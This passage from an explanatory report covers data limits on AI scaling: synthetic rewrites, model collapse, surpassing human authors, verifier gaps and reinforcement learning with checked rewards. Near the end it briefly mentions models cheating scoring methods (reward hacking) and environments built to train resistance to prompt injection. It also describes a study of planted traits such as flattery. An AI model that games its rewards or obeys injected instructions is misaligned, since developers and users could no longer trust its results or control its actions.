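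That makes it harder to settle a dispute about large models. According to Roberts and colleagues, the scaling law in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) implies that rewriting should stop helping above 7 billion parameters. They respond that rewrites lowered their 22-billion-parameter model's average loss from 1.061 to 0.983. But a third of that improvement comes from one source, a collection of code in 100 programming languages. The run also had plenty of new human text, so we can't tell from it whether a model of that size would gain from rewrites of text it had already used up.

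#### When human text is scarce

The second set of experiments is closer to a real shortage. Roberts and colleagues used only 5 billion tokens of human text and trained models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For each model, they first trained a rewriter of the same size on one pass over the same text. To teach the rewriter to follow instructions, they then trained it on 1,000 example rewrites from a stronger model, GLM-5.2. Those examples totaled only 7 million tokens, so the rewriter could learn little about the world from them.

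Models trained only on human text began to overfit after about three passes. At every model size, the best mixture of human and rewritten text beat the best run on human text alone. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% with enough compute for 3 passes over the human text to 71% with enough for 24. By the cost formula, a model with the larger budget trains on about 81 billion tokens. Of these, 58 billion are rewrites, and the rest come from training on each human document nearly five times.

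The accounting leaves out the compute used to train the rewriter, which equals one pass over the text. Including it would add a third to the smallest compute budget but only 4% to the largest. For factual and common-sense questions, rewrites helped only when there was enough compute for more than six passes. The gains were also smaller when the researchers started from a different collection of web text.

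#### Do better rewriters help?

If better models produced better rewrites, developers could repeat the process, with each model rewriting the text to train a better successor.

Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto (2025), in *Self-Improvement via Synthetic Data Augmentation*, found little sign of this. They trained models further on small collections of documents, then asked them questions about the subject. When Llama 3.1 8B trained on its own rewrites of the passages in QuALITY, a reading test, its performance rose by 16.6%, compared with at most 3.5% from the original passages. But better rewriters added little. Going from a 3-billion-parameter rewriter to an 8-billion one improved the trained model by 3.8%, and going from 8 to 70 billion added 1.2%. Training the rewriter on the documents beforehand made no difference. Roberts and colleagues cite a much larger study in which the benefit of bigger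 rewriters also levelled off, at around 3 billion parameters.

This seems compatible with the large gains in code. SmolLM2 had learned from sources missing from the human text, while a rewriter trained on the same documents as its successor has nothing similar to add. Restating a paragraph is also easy enough that a small model can do it nearly as well as a large one. Rewriting therefore seems to help once or twice, but there is little evidence that it can drive repeated self-improvement.

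### Model collapse

A common objection to synthetic data is that models trained on the output of other models get worse with each generation, which researchers call model collapse. Suppose one human document in a million mentions some fact, and a model learns these frequencies perfectly. If it writes a million documents, the chance that none mentions the fact is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. If none does, a successor trained only on those documents cannot learn the fact, and neither can any later model in the chain. Other errors accumulate in the same way.

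Shumailov and colleagues made this problem widely known with a 2024 paper in Nature. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they found that careless training on model output irreversibly damages a model, as rare events disappear and the model's behaviour becomes much narrower.

Their result depends on synthetic text replacing human text. In the same year, Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued that collapse is avoidable if developers keep the human text and add synthetic text to it. In the example above, the documents that mention the rare fact would then remain available to every new model. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) likewise reports that collapse is inevitable with purely synthetic data, but a high enough share of human data keeps training stable.

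Researchers disagree about how much human text is enough to prevent collapse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis that analyses simple statistical models, argues that even 1% human text changes the outcome qualitatively. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small, fixed shares of human text don't prevent collapse. *Context Collapse* describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse, which can mean that a model stops improving as its dataset grows or, much more seriously, that it gets worse with every generation.

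The practical evidence on rewriting is reassuring. In Roberts and colleagues' experiments, models improved with up to 71% synthetic text. Each rewrite starts from a human document, so rare facts are more likely to survive than when a model writes freely. Even free writing can help if the human text stays in the mixture. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, a 300-million-parameter model generated text without any prompt, and a new model of the same size did better than the first after training on both that text and the original data. These experiments cover only one generation, though, so they can't rule out damage that builds up slowly over many generations.

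Developers can protect the human text they already have. New web pages are a bigger problem, because it is hard to tell which ones a model wrote. Roberts and colleagues used only pages archived before 2023 to reduce machine-written text.

A related worry is that repeated training will exaggerate a model's bad habits. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery, superstitious optimism or a low opinion of humanity. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.) They then trained a series of models, each on text from the one before. The traits mostly stayed the same or faded. When the models wrote free-form documents, the trait grew by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 runs. Growth could also depend on small changes in training. In one chat experiment,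 a superstitious trait grew when the first model was trained on 24 examples but faded when it was trained on 26. Models in which a trait did grow usually became less coherent, and one eventually answered almost entirely in emojis.

The exception was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour some answers over others. When each round continued from the previous model and favoured that model's own answers, traits reliably grew stronger. Starting each round from the original model mostly prevented this. The study measured personality traits, so it is weak evidence about whether rare knowledge survives, but it suggests that training on model-written text doesn't usually cause runaway changes in behaviour.

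### How many more years of scaling this allows

*Pre-training under infinite compute* cites growth rates at which the need for text doubles each year under the Chinchilla rule, while the web grows by 3%. A method that makes text go x times as far therefore offsets ln(x) / ln(2/1.03) years of growth in need relative to supply. The table applies this formula to the main results.

| Method | Text goes further by | Years of growth | Source |
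|---|---|---|---|
| Four passes instead of one | 3.7 times | 2.0 | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| Strong weight decay, single model | 2.1 times | 1.1 | *Pre-training under infinite compute* |
| Strong weight decay, five-model ensemble | 3.75 times | 2.0 | *Pre-training under infinite compute* |
| The same, estimated limit | 5.2 times | 2.5 | *Pre-training under infinite compute* |
| Hidden tokens, added to strong weight decay | 1.3 times | 0.4 | Xu and colleagues |
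| 32 separate rewrites per document | 1.5 times | 0.6 | Kim and colleagues |
| Documents extended with written reasoning | 1.8 times | 0.9 | Kim and colleagues |

Villalobos and colleagues' forecast that text will run out in about 2028 already includes repetition, so the first row doesn't push that date back, but the other methods could. Kim and colleagues found that their synthetic documents still helped when they also used ensembles. If the gains multiply, five-model ensembles and extended documents together would make text go 6.75 times as far and delay the shortage by 2.9 years. If only the gain from strong weight decay carries over to large models, the delay is about one year. A reasonable estimate is one to three extra years, but researchers measured these data efficiencies on datasets thousands of times smaller than those used to train leading models.

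Progress during those years would probably be slower than before. The single model with strong weight decay used about 1,100 times the Chinchilla-optimal compute for its amount of text. A developer whose compute grows fourfold a year needs about five years to increase it that much, and so couldn't get the full gain as soon as new text ran out.

These gains are also mostly in predicting human text. Models with lower loss did do better on tests of common sense and school science, where Kim and colleagues report improvements of 5% to 9%. But a model with the lowest possible loss would give each continuation, including mistaken ones, the same probability that people have of writing it. None of these experiments tested whether a model could solve problems that the people who wrote its training text couldn't.

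## Can a model trained on human text become better than its authors?

A model can outperform every author in its training data, even though pretraining rewards it for predicting what people would write. It does this mainly by making fewer mistakes and by combining what different people know. Human text is much less help with skills that none of its authors had, so a model needs some other training signal to learn them.

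### The imitation argument

Suppose a model learns from k authors who each write an equal share of the answers to every question. Its loss is lowest when its probabilities match those of the whole group. If it then picks answers at random according to those probabilities, its expected score R is the average of the authors' scores:

R(model) = [R(author 1) + ... + R(author k)] / k

A model that perfectly imitates a group of authors is right as often as they are on average, so it can't be right more often than the best of them. If three authors are right 90%, 60% and 30% of the time, the model is right 60% of the time. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that this limit holds even with unlimited data and a model that can learn any function, so neither more text nor a larger network would help.

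The proof assumes that the model picks answers in proportion to their probabilities and that every author is equally likely to write about every question. Often neither condition holds for real models.

### Predicting people can be harder than being one of them

A different reply, made by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), is that predicting text can take more skill than writing it. For example, a web page might list products of two large prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The page's author only had to multiply, but a model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict what comes next. Similarly, scientists write up their results after doing the experiment, while a perfect predictor would have to foresee them.

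Some evidence suggests that people find ordinary text hard to predict. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess the next token in passages from the web. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Seven people who made over 500 guesses each did no better than the rest. The gap was considerably smaller for tokens that were whole words, so it may be partly because people are unfamiliar with tokens. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may predict better because they store more general knowledge, and that they could still be poor at planning.

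Yudkowsky's argument shows that pretraining still rewards improvement after a model reaches human level, but not that training will get a model much further. One commenter who defended the essay noted that practically any task, including chess and calculating digits of pi, can be done better than humans do it.

A model's ability to predict text also differs from the quality of what it writes. A model that can predict exactly which mistake an author is about to make will make the same mistake when it continues the author's text. Pretraining could therefore produce abilities that don't show up in a model's answers until further training rewards it for using them.

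### Averaging out individual mistakes

A setting called temperature controls how a model picks its answers. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each answer with the probability it has assigned to that answer. Near 0, it almost always picks the most likely answer, which works like a vote among the authors. If the authors make different mistakes, the correct answer can win even when most of them get it wrong.

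Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters on written records of games from the website Lichess, without telling them the rules. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another saw games by players up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. Near temperature 0, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 played at a rating of about 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 would score about 95% against one rated 1000.

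Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. A low temperature raised the chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but it helped much more in some positions, probably because it stopped the model from copying an occasional blunder.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that more than carelessness separates a 1500 player from a 2000 player. The stronger players' moves also varied less, so a vote could correct less. Averaging can remove mistakes that people don't share, but it can't supply an idea that none of them had. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

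### Combining what different people know

People often share misconceptions, in which case a majority vote fails. A model can still do well if the people who understand a subject write most of the text about it. Suppose a doctor answers 90% of medical questions correctly but only 10% of legal ones, and a lawyer does the reverse. On an even mix of questions, each is right half the time. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, a model that imitates the text perfectly is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time, even at temperature 1.

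*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested both effects with simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors, the trained model answered over 80% of questions correctly. When errors were not independent, models still came close to perfect accuracy with experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, if there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects.

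Questions that no single expert could answer were harder. For example, one expert might know who wrote a book and another where that writer was born, but neither could name the birthplace of the book's author. A model with 1 billion parameters answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guesses based on which names appear together. It answered over 60% correctly when it could write out the intermediate step first. Abreu and colleagues point out that this splits the question into two, each of which one expert could answer.

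This is how a chatbot can know more than any specialist does outside their own field, for example more law than a doctor. Combining facts from different fields could also lead to discoveries, but a task that requires looking up two facts in a row is a very weak test of that. Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

### The human-quality ceiling

The remaining limit is close to what Tom Davidson, in his Forethought essay on data bottlenecks, calls the human-quality ceiling. He defines it as the quality of the best data that developers could easily derive from human expertise or from things people have built. He admits the concept is vague. The ceiling also varies by field, since the best available chess games are much further above the average game than the best small talk is above the average conversation.

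Davidson argues that past improvements in data have only moved its quality closer to this ceiling by extracting quality that already existed, for example through filtering. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) reports that a project called DCLM used a model to select web pages, and that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on them scored 64% on MMLU with 40% less compute than the previous best method. As models have improved, developers have turned to more expensive sources. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, and the startup Mechanize turns real software into RL environments, where a model practises automatically scored tasks.

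Above the ceiling there is nothing left to extract, so developers or their models have to construct better data. Davidson expects this to be harder and to cause a one-time slowdown, but not to stop progress. His main reason is that it's often easier to set a difficult problem and check the answer than to solve it. For example, an engineer can write a program that measures how fast other programs run without knowing how to write the fastest one. He thinks human experts already build RL environments that yield data above the ceiling. He also notes that data in many areas has been approaching the ceiling, and if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

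### Where a better training signal can come from

People's ratings of answers become less useful as a model approaches the raters' own level of ability. Yang and colleagues argue that human feedback may no longer provide enough information once the model matches the people giving the feedback. At least four sources of training signal don't require anyone to already know a better answer.

The most direct way for a model to surpass its authors is to learn from experiments or from programs that check its answers. A laboratory can measure whether a new material conducts electricity, and a computer can run code to see if it passes a test. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the second kind of check. Both kinds can reward answers that nobody has written down, and experiments can also reveal facts missing from all existing text. But many tasks have no reliable check, and experiments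 can be slow and expensive.

A model can also use more computation on each answer, as people do when they work on a paragraph for hours. Abreu and colleagues' model did much better when it wrote out an intermediate step. Iterated amplification trains a model to give straight away the better answers that longer reasoning produces. This training adds no new facts about the world, and any mistakes in the longer reasoning go into the training data.

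If a model is better at checking answers than at producing them, it can pick out its own best answers and train on those. The training signal comes from knowledge the model already has but doesn't reliably use when it writes.

Finally, models can improve by competing. The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and far surpassed Stockfish, a leading conventional chess engine. An opponent that improves along with the model keeps exposing weaknesses that a fixed set of human games might not. In chess, the rules settle who won. Debate applies the same idea to questions that a judge has to decide, so it only helps if arguing for the truth usually wins.

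### The generation-verification gap

The generation-verification gap is the amount by which a model is better at checking answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure it by how much a checker improves a set of answers. Let f(y|x) be the probability that a model f gives answer y to question x. A checker g scores each answer, and a rule turns the score into a weight w(x, y), such as 1 for answers that pass and 0 for the rest. The filtered answers then have the distribution

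f_w(y|x) = f(y|x) × w(x, y) / (the sum of f(y'|x) × w(x, y') over all answers y')

If J is the average quality of the answers, the gap is

gap(f, g) = J(f_w) − J(f)

When f and g are the same model, this is how much it can improve its training data by filtering its own answers.

The checker can be quite unreliable. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly, every question is equally hard for it, and its checks accept 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the result would be:

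| | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Accepted answers | 320 | 180 | 64% |

The gap is 24 percentage points, although the checker misjudges 26% of all answers. Suppose the model writes four answers to each question and keeps the first one that passes. The checker accepts half of all answers, so at least one of the four passes for 1 − 0.5^4 = 94% of questions. For the other 6%, the model has to keep a rejected answer, and only 16% of those are correct. The kept answers are therefore correct for 0.94 × 0.64 + 0.06 × 0.16 = 61% of questions. A model that learned to reproduce them would get 61% right on its first attempt, up from 40%.

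#### Why the gains level off

If the checker made independent mistakes each time, filtering the dataset again would raise the share of correct answers from 64% to 83%. But if it always accepts the same wrong answers, a second round removes nothing, because every remaining answer has already passed.

Real models seem closer to the second case. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on their own filtered answers to school mathematics problems. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every size. The models' answers also became less varied, so after several rounds they were less likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest the models may fail to recognise rare correct answers and settle on wrong ones.

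Even a perfect checker doesn't remove the limit. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, analyse a model that repeatedly trains on its own correct answers. Leaving out a small correction, they prove that with high probability

V_next ≥ 1 − g − K/√(nV)

V is the share of answers that are correct now, and V_next is the share after another round. n is the number of questions, and g is the share of questions on which the model does much worse than its average. K depends on the model and on how certain the guarantee must be. A better model produces more correct answers to train on, which makes the next round more effective.

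With made-up values of n = 1,000, K = 5 and g = 0.05, a model that starts at 30% has a guaranteed score of 66% after one round, 76% after two and 77% after three, and the guarantee hardly rises after that. If the model starts at 2%, the formula guarantees nothing, because the model has too few correct answers to learn from. Filtering therefore works best on problems of moderate difficulty.

#### Which tasks have a gap?

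On mathematics problems, Song and colleagues found positive gaps for medium and large models when they reasoned before giving a score, but mostly none for the smallest. Checking takes some skill too, and this was clearer with 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, where a person can easily check a finished grid. Filtering raised a 72-billion-parameter model from 9% correct to 26%, but the 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing.

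For trivia questions, the gap was below one percentage point at every size. Song and colleagues argue that a model either learned a fact or didn't, so it gains little by checking its answer. In *The Future of Facts*, however, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and found that the models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. They also retained this ability better than the ability to produce the answer after training on unrelated facts. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar gap for real facts with moderate coverage, such as older basketball scores.

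The two results may be compatible. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre mostly tested whether a model could judge an answer supplied by someone else. Filtering works only if the model itself produces the right answer at least occasionally, because recognising a name doesn't help if it is never among the candidates.

They also describe an aesthetic gap. Many people can recognise great prose without being able to write it, and language models have preferred the work of stronger models to their own. This gap could provide training signal for essays, strategy or scientific judgement, where no program can check the answer. This kind of gap is the hardest to measure, because no objective score shows whether the checker's preferences are right.

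## How does reinforcement learning get past the limit of human data, and where does it stall?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), people still supply most of the problems and the means of checking the answers, but nobody has to show the model how to solve the problems. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists what a program can score: whether an answer is correct, how many tests code passes, whether a plan meets its constraints, whether a proof is valid, and how well a design performs in a simulator.

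### How a model learns from checked answers

Most developers use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the standard choice for RLVR. It repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several different answers to the same problem.
2. A program gives each answer a reward r, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
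3. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage, A = (r − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model writes eight answers and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The table shows how these advantages change with the number of correct answers.

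| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success and strongly discourages a rare failure. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from that problem, even though it used just as much compute as it would have on a mix of right and wrong answers.

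If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that G answers include at least one right and one wrong is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. For 16 answers, this is 81% when the model succeeds one time in 10, 15% when it succeeds one time in 100, and 1.6% when it succeeds one time in 1,000. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* notes that rewards are especially sparse when a model hasn't seen a subject or style of reasoning before. RLVR therefore relies on pretraining to produce a model that sometimes succeeds.

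The full objective also limits how much the model changes at once. Each answer contributes

min(q × A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × K

Here q is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip function keeps q between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, a good answer adds nothing more to the objective once training has made it 20% more likely. K measures how far the model has moved from an earlier copy of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving.

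### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* called the model "quite influential."

DeepSeek produced R1-Zero by applying RL directly to V3-Base, a pretrained model, skipping the usual stage of training on demonstrations. In each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. A program rewarded correct final answers and the use of markers that separated the reasoning from the answer, but it didn't score the reasoning itself.

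During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, even though DeepSeek hadn't given it any examples of checking its own work.

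But DeepSeek credits V3-Base's pretraining text with giving the model plausible solutions for RL to select from. That text included a great deal of mathematics and code, along with web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. The training curve also jumps at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, so some of the gain came from letting the model reason for longer.

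The human contribution was small by the standards of pretraining. DeepSeek lists these sets of problems with automatic checks:

| Subject | Problems | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | The final number, expression or equation |
| Programming | 17,000 | Whether the code passes a set of tests |
| Physics, chemistry, biology and other sciences | 22,000 | The option chosen in a multiple-choice question |
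| Logic | 15,000 | The option or number given |

The mathematics, science and logic questions contain about 13 million tokens, based on the average lengths DeepSeek reports. That is roughly a millionth of the 14.8 trillion tokens in V3's pretraining data. The list of questions may be incomplete, because the reported number of steps and passes implies about 208,000 distinct questions for R1-Zero, but the amount of text is still tiny by comparison. Models also helped build the checks. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote candidate tests for a collection of competitive programming problems whose official tests were secret. DeepSeek discarded the tests that correct programs failed and kept ones that exposed faulty programs.

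R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and the model did poorly at general writing. To make the released model, R1, DeepSeek first trained V3-Base on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. R1-Zero generated these examples, and people and another model revised their style. Accuracy on the AIME was only 59.0% after this step, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples, but more RL brought it back up to 74.0%. DeepSeek then trained on about 800,000 examples, including 600,000 reasoning examples mostly filtered from a model's own answers, and finished with another round of RL. The released R1 scored 79.8%.

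DeepSeek puts the cost of all this at $294,000, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. That excludes the cost of pretraining V3-Base, on which all this work depended.

### Removing people from the problem-setting

R1 still needed problems that people had written or collected. A 2025 method called Absolute Zero removes this requirement by having a single model both invent problems and solve them. In each problem, the model has to predict a short program's output, find an input that would make it produce a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. Running the code in Python gives a correct result to check the answer against, so no person has to work it out.

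The model also earns a reward for setting good problems. If the solver succeeds on a share s of its attempts, the reward for the problem is 1 − s, or zero if s is zero. A problem the solver gets right one time in eight earns 0.875, while one it always or never solves earns nothing. This reward steers the problem-setter away from problems that give GRPO no training signal, and problems get harder as the solver improves. The researchers reported that a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way did slightly better on average in mathematics and programming than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of human-written problems.

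The "zero" in Absolute Zero is a little misleading, since the model had already learned from human text and code in pretraining. The method also gets its answers from a program interpreter, so it can't check the answers to problems it might invent in history or medicine.

Games provide another source of problems. In SPIRAL, also from 2025, a language model learns by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did. It plays simple two-player games, including tic-tac-toe, a small version of poker and a negotiation game. SPIRAL compares each result with the average for the same role in the game, because moving first can be an advantage. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on the poker game alone, with no mathematics problems, reportedly raised its scores on mathematics tests by more than 8%. Some of that gain could come from better use of existing knowledge, such as completing an answer in the expected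 format.

A model can also stop learning from self-play. Two perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw, so a model that masters the game gets the same reward every time. A model can keep improving at chess for much longer, but someone has to find or build games that teach skills useful elsewhere.

*ReSyn* (2026) automatically generates many reasoning environments, pairing each question with its own checking program. This works as long as the checks are sound. Reviewing the code for one puzzle lets a person check thousands of questions at once, but an error in that code will also affect thousands of rewards.

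### Does RL teach new skills?

RLVR can reward an answer that no author would have written, but only if the model produces it first. Researchers therefore disagree about whether RL extends what a model can do or only makes it more reliable.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that it mostly does the latter. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A made-up example with two problems shows why the choice of k matters:

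| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is eight times as likely to be right on its first attempt, but it can no longer solve problem B.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images, using models with up to 32 billion parameters. RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On a mathematics test called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, RL raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

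Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models had solved, and found that the base model had given at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems. Random guessing is also very unlikely to produce code that passes a full set of tests. The lower variety of the RL-trained model's answers doesn't fully explain the result either, because a gap remained when the researchers made them as varied as the base model's.

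With distillation, by contrast, a model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model however many attempts each was given, presumably because it learned methods from a stronger teacher. If Yue and colleagues are right about RL in general, the pretrained model limits what RL can achieve, and a shortage of good human text would still hold back developers who have no stronger model to distill.

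RL would still have a lot of room to improve models below that ceiling. All six RL algorithms in the comparison left pass@1 more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256. Greater reliability is also valuable in itself, since a user usually wants one good answer and may have no way to pick the right one out of 256.

On the other side of the dispute, the 2025 study ProRL argues that sufficiently long RL training lets a model solve some problems that its base model fails even with many attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims gains beyond the base model.

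The question is hard to settle with ordinary language models because nobody knows exactly what their pretraining covered. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial puzzle. The puzzle's rules replace strings of letters with single letters. For example, "ae" may become "c", and "bc" may become "a". During pretraining, the model saw chains of these single steps. During RL, it had to reduce a long string to one target letter within 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the hardest puzzles one step at a time.

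The pretrained model solved none of the puzzles at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, it could reliably solve such puzzles within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a". These shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and became more common than single steps by about round 12,500, so a short training run would have ended before most of the change.

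RL could start because 60% of its training puzzles were short enough to solve in the ordinary way. The model could learn from those first, then use shortcuts on puzzles on which it had previously earned no reward.

Training the model only on its own correct answers worked faster at first but then levelled off. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute the difference to how GRPO uses failures. Suppose an invalid step appears in one of the two correct answers and five of the six wrong ones in the earlier group of eight. Copying the correct answers would teach the model to repeat the step. Under GRPO, the step's total advantage is 1.73 − 5 × 0.58 = −1.2, so training makes it less likely.

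The researchers report a similar result for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. After RL, it found valid shortcut solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before RL. The shortcuts also worked with new variables and on a type of circuit that hadn't required them in training.

This is good evidence that RL can build new procedures, but it built them from steps the model already knew. The puzzles were hard mainly because of the 256-token limit, and changing the pretraining data changed which strategies emerged. The results are therefore compatible with Yue and colleagues' finding that typical RL runs in 2025 added little. RL seems able to go beyond what a base model can practically do if training is long and includes problems of suitable difficulty. It is much less clear that RL can supply basic knowledge or skills that pretraining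 left out.

### One score for thousands of tokens

RLVR gets little information from each answer. A score of right or wrong carries at most one bit, when the model succeeds half the time. At a 1% success rate, it carries 0.08 bits on average. R1-Zero could write up to 65,536 tokens for each score. In pretraining, the model predicts every token, and at a loss of 2.0 nats, each token of human text carries 2.9 bits. Much of that is unpredictable detail of no use to the model, while the reward depends only on what the developer wants. Even so, the difference in information per token is large, and it grows as tasks get longer.

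A single score also doesn't show which part of an answer helped. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second model to estimate the final reward from a partial answer. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that this is particularly hard for long reasoning, since the model may later contradict what it has written. The older algorithm came close to GRPO on a mathematics test when carefully tuned, but it needed extra memory and compute for the second model. Developers can instead score individual steps if they have a reliable way to judge them.

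Some checks are also slow. Testing a change to a large program can take much longer than comparing two numbers, and DeepSeek says this kept it from using RL extensively on software engineering. R1 improved on DeepSeek-V3's score from 36.2% to 65.9% on LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, but only from 42.0% to 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, which uses bugs from real software projects. DeepSeek suggested running the slow tests in the background while training continues, so better engineering can reduce the delay.

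The RL stage could also have used much more compute. Even if every answer from R1-Zero had reached the length limit, the model would have generated only about 211 billion tokens. Assuming ten operations per parameter to generate each token, train on it and compare the model with its earlier copy, the total is 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Pretraining V3-Base took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule. The RL stage therefore used at most 2.4% as much compute, and a developer could have made it 40 times larger before it matched pretraining.

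That kind of growth can happen only once, because when RL takes up a large share of the budget, it can't keep growing faster than the budget. Larger runs also need new problems, because the ones a model always solves no longer teach it anything. Yue and colleagues found that increasing the number of answers per problem from 8 to 32 slightly improved pass@k, but not enough to overtake the base model. They left open whether much larger runs would do so.

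### The supply of environments

An RL environment for office work or computer security takes more effort to build than a list of mathematics questions. Someone has to create realistic tasks, decide what counts as success and design a scoring method that a model can't easily cheat. Peter McIntyre heads Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI developers. He says in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that a shortage of human expertise severely limits this work. One of the company's projects trains models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. The tasks have to come from people who are very good at such attacks, and McIntyre says few are available to hire. He warns that "if you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop".

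McIntyre sells environments, so he has a commercial reason to stress how difficult they are to make. But his account fits how GRPO works. An environment loses its value once the model always succeeds in it, and the next one has to be harder, so fewer people can design it.

More spending on data may solve part of the problem. According to Transformer, AI companies' spending on data from outside suppliers has risen to billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions for compute. Some guess that around 20% of compute goes into generating data. Tom Davidson of Forethought expects demand to increase supply, telling Transformer that "the market economy will find a way". Automatic methods such as ReSyn and Absolute Zero could also help, at least in areas where a program can check the answers. They will help less with tasks that depend on unwritten professional knowledge, since a model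 can't build a realistic test of something that neither it nor its training data covers.

### Transfer to other tasks

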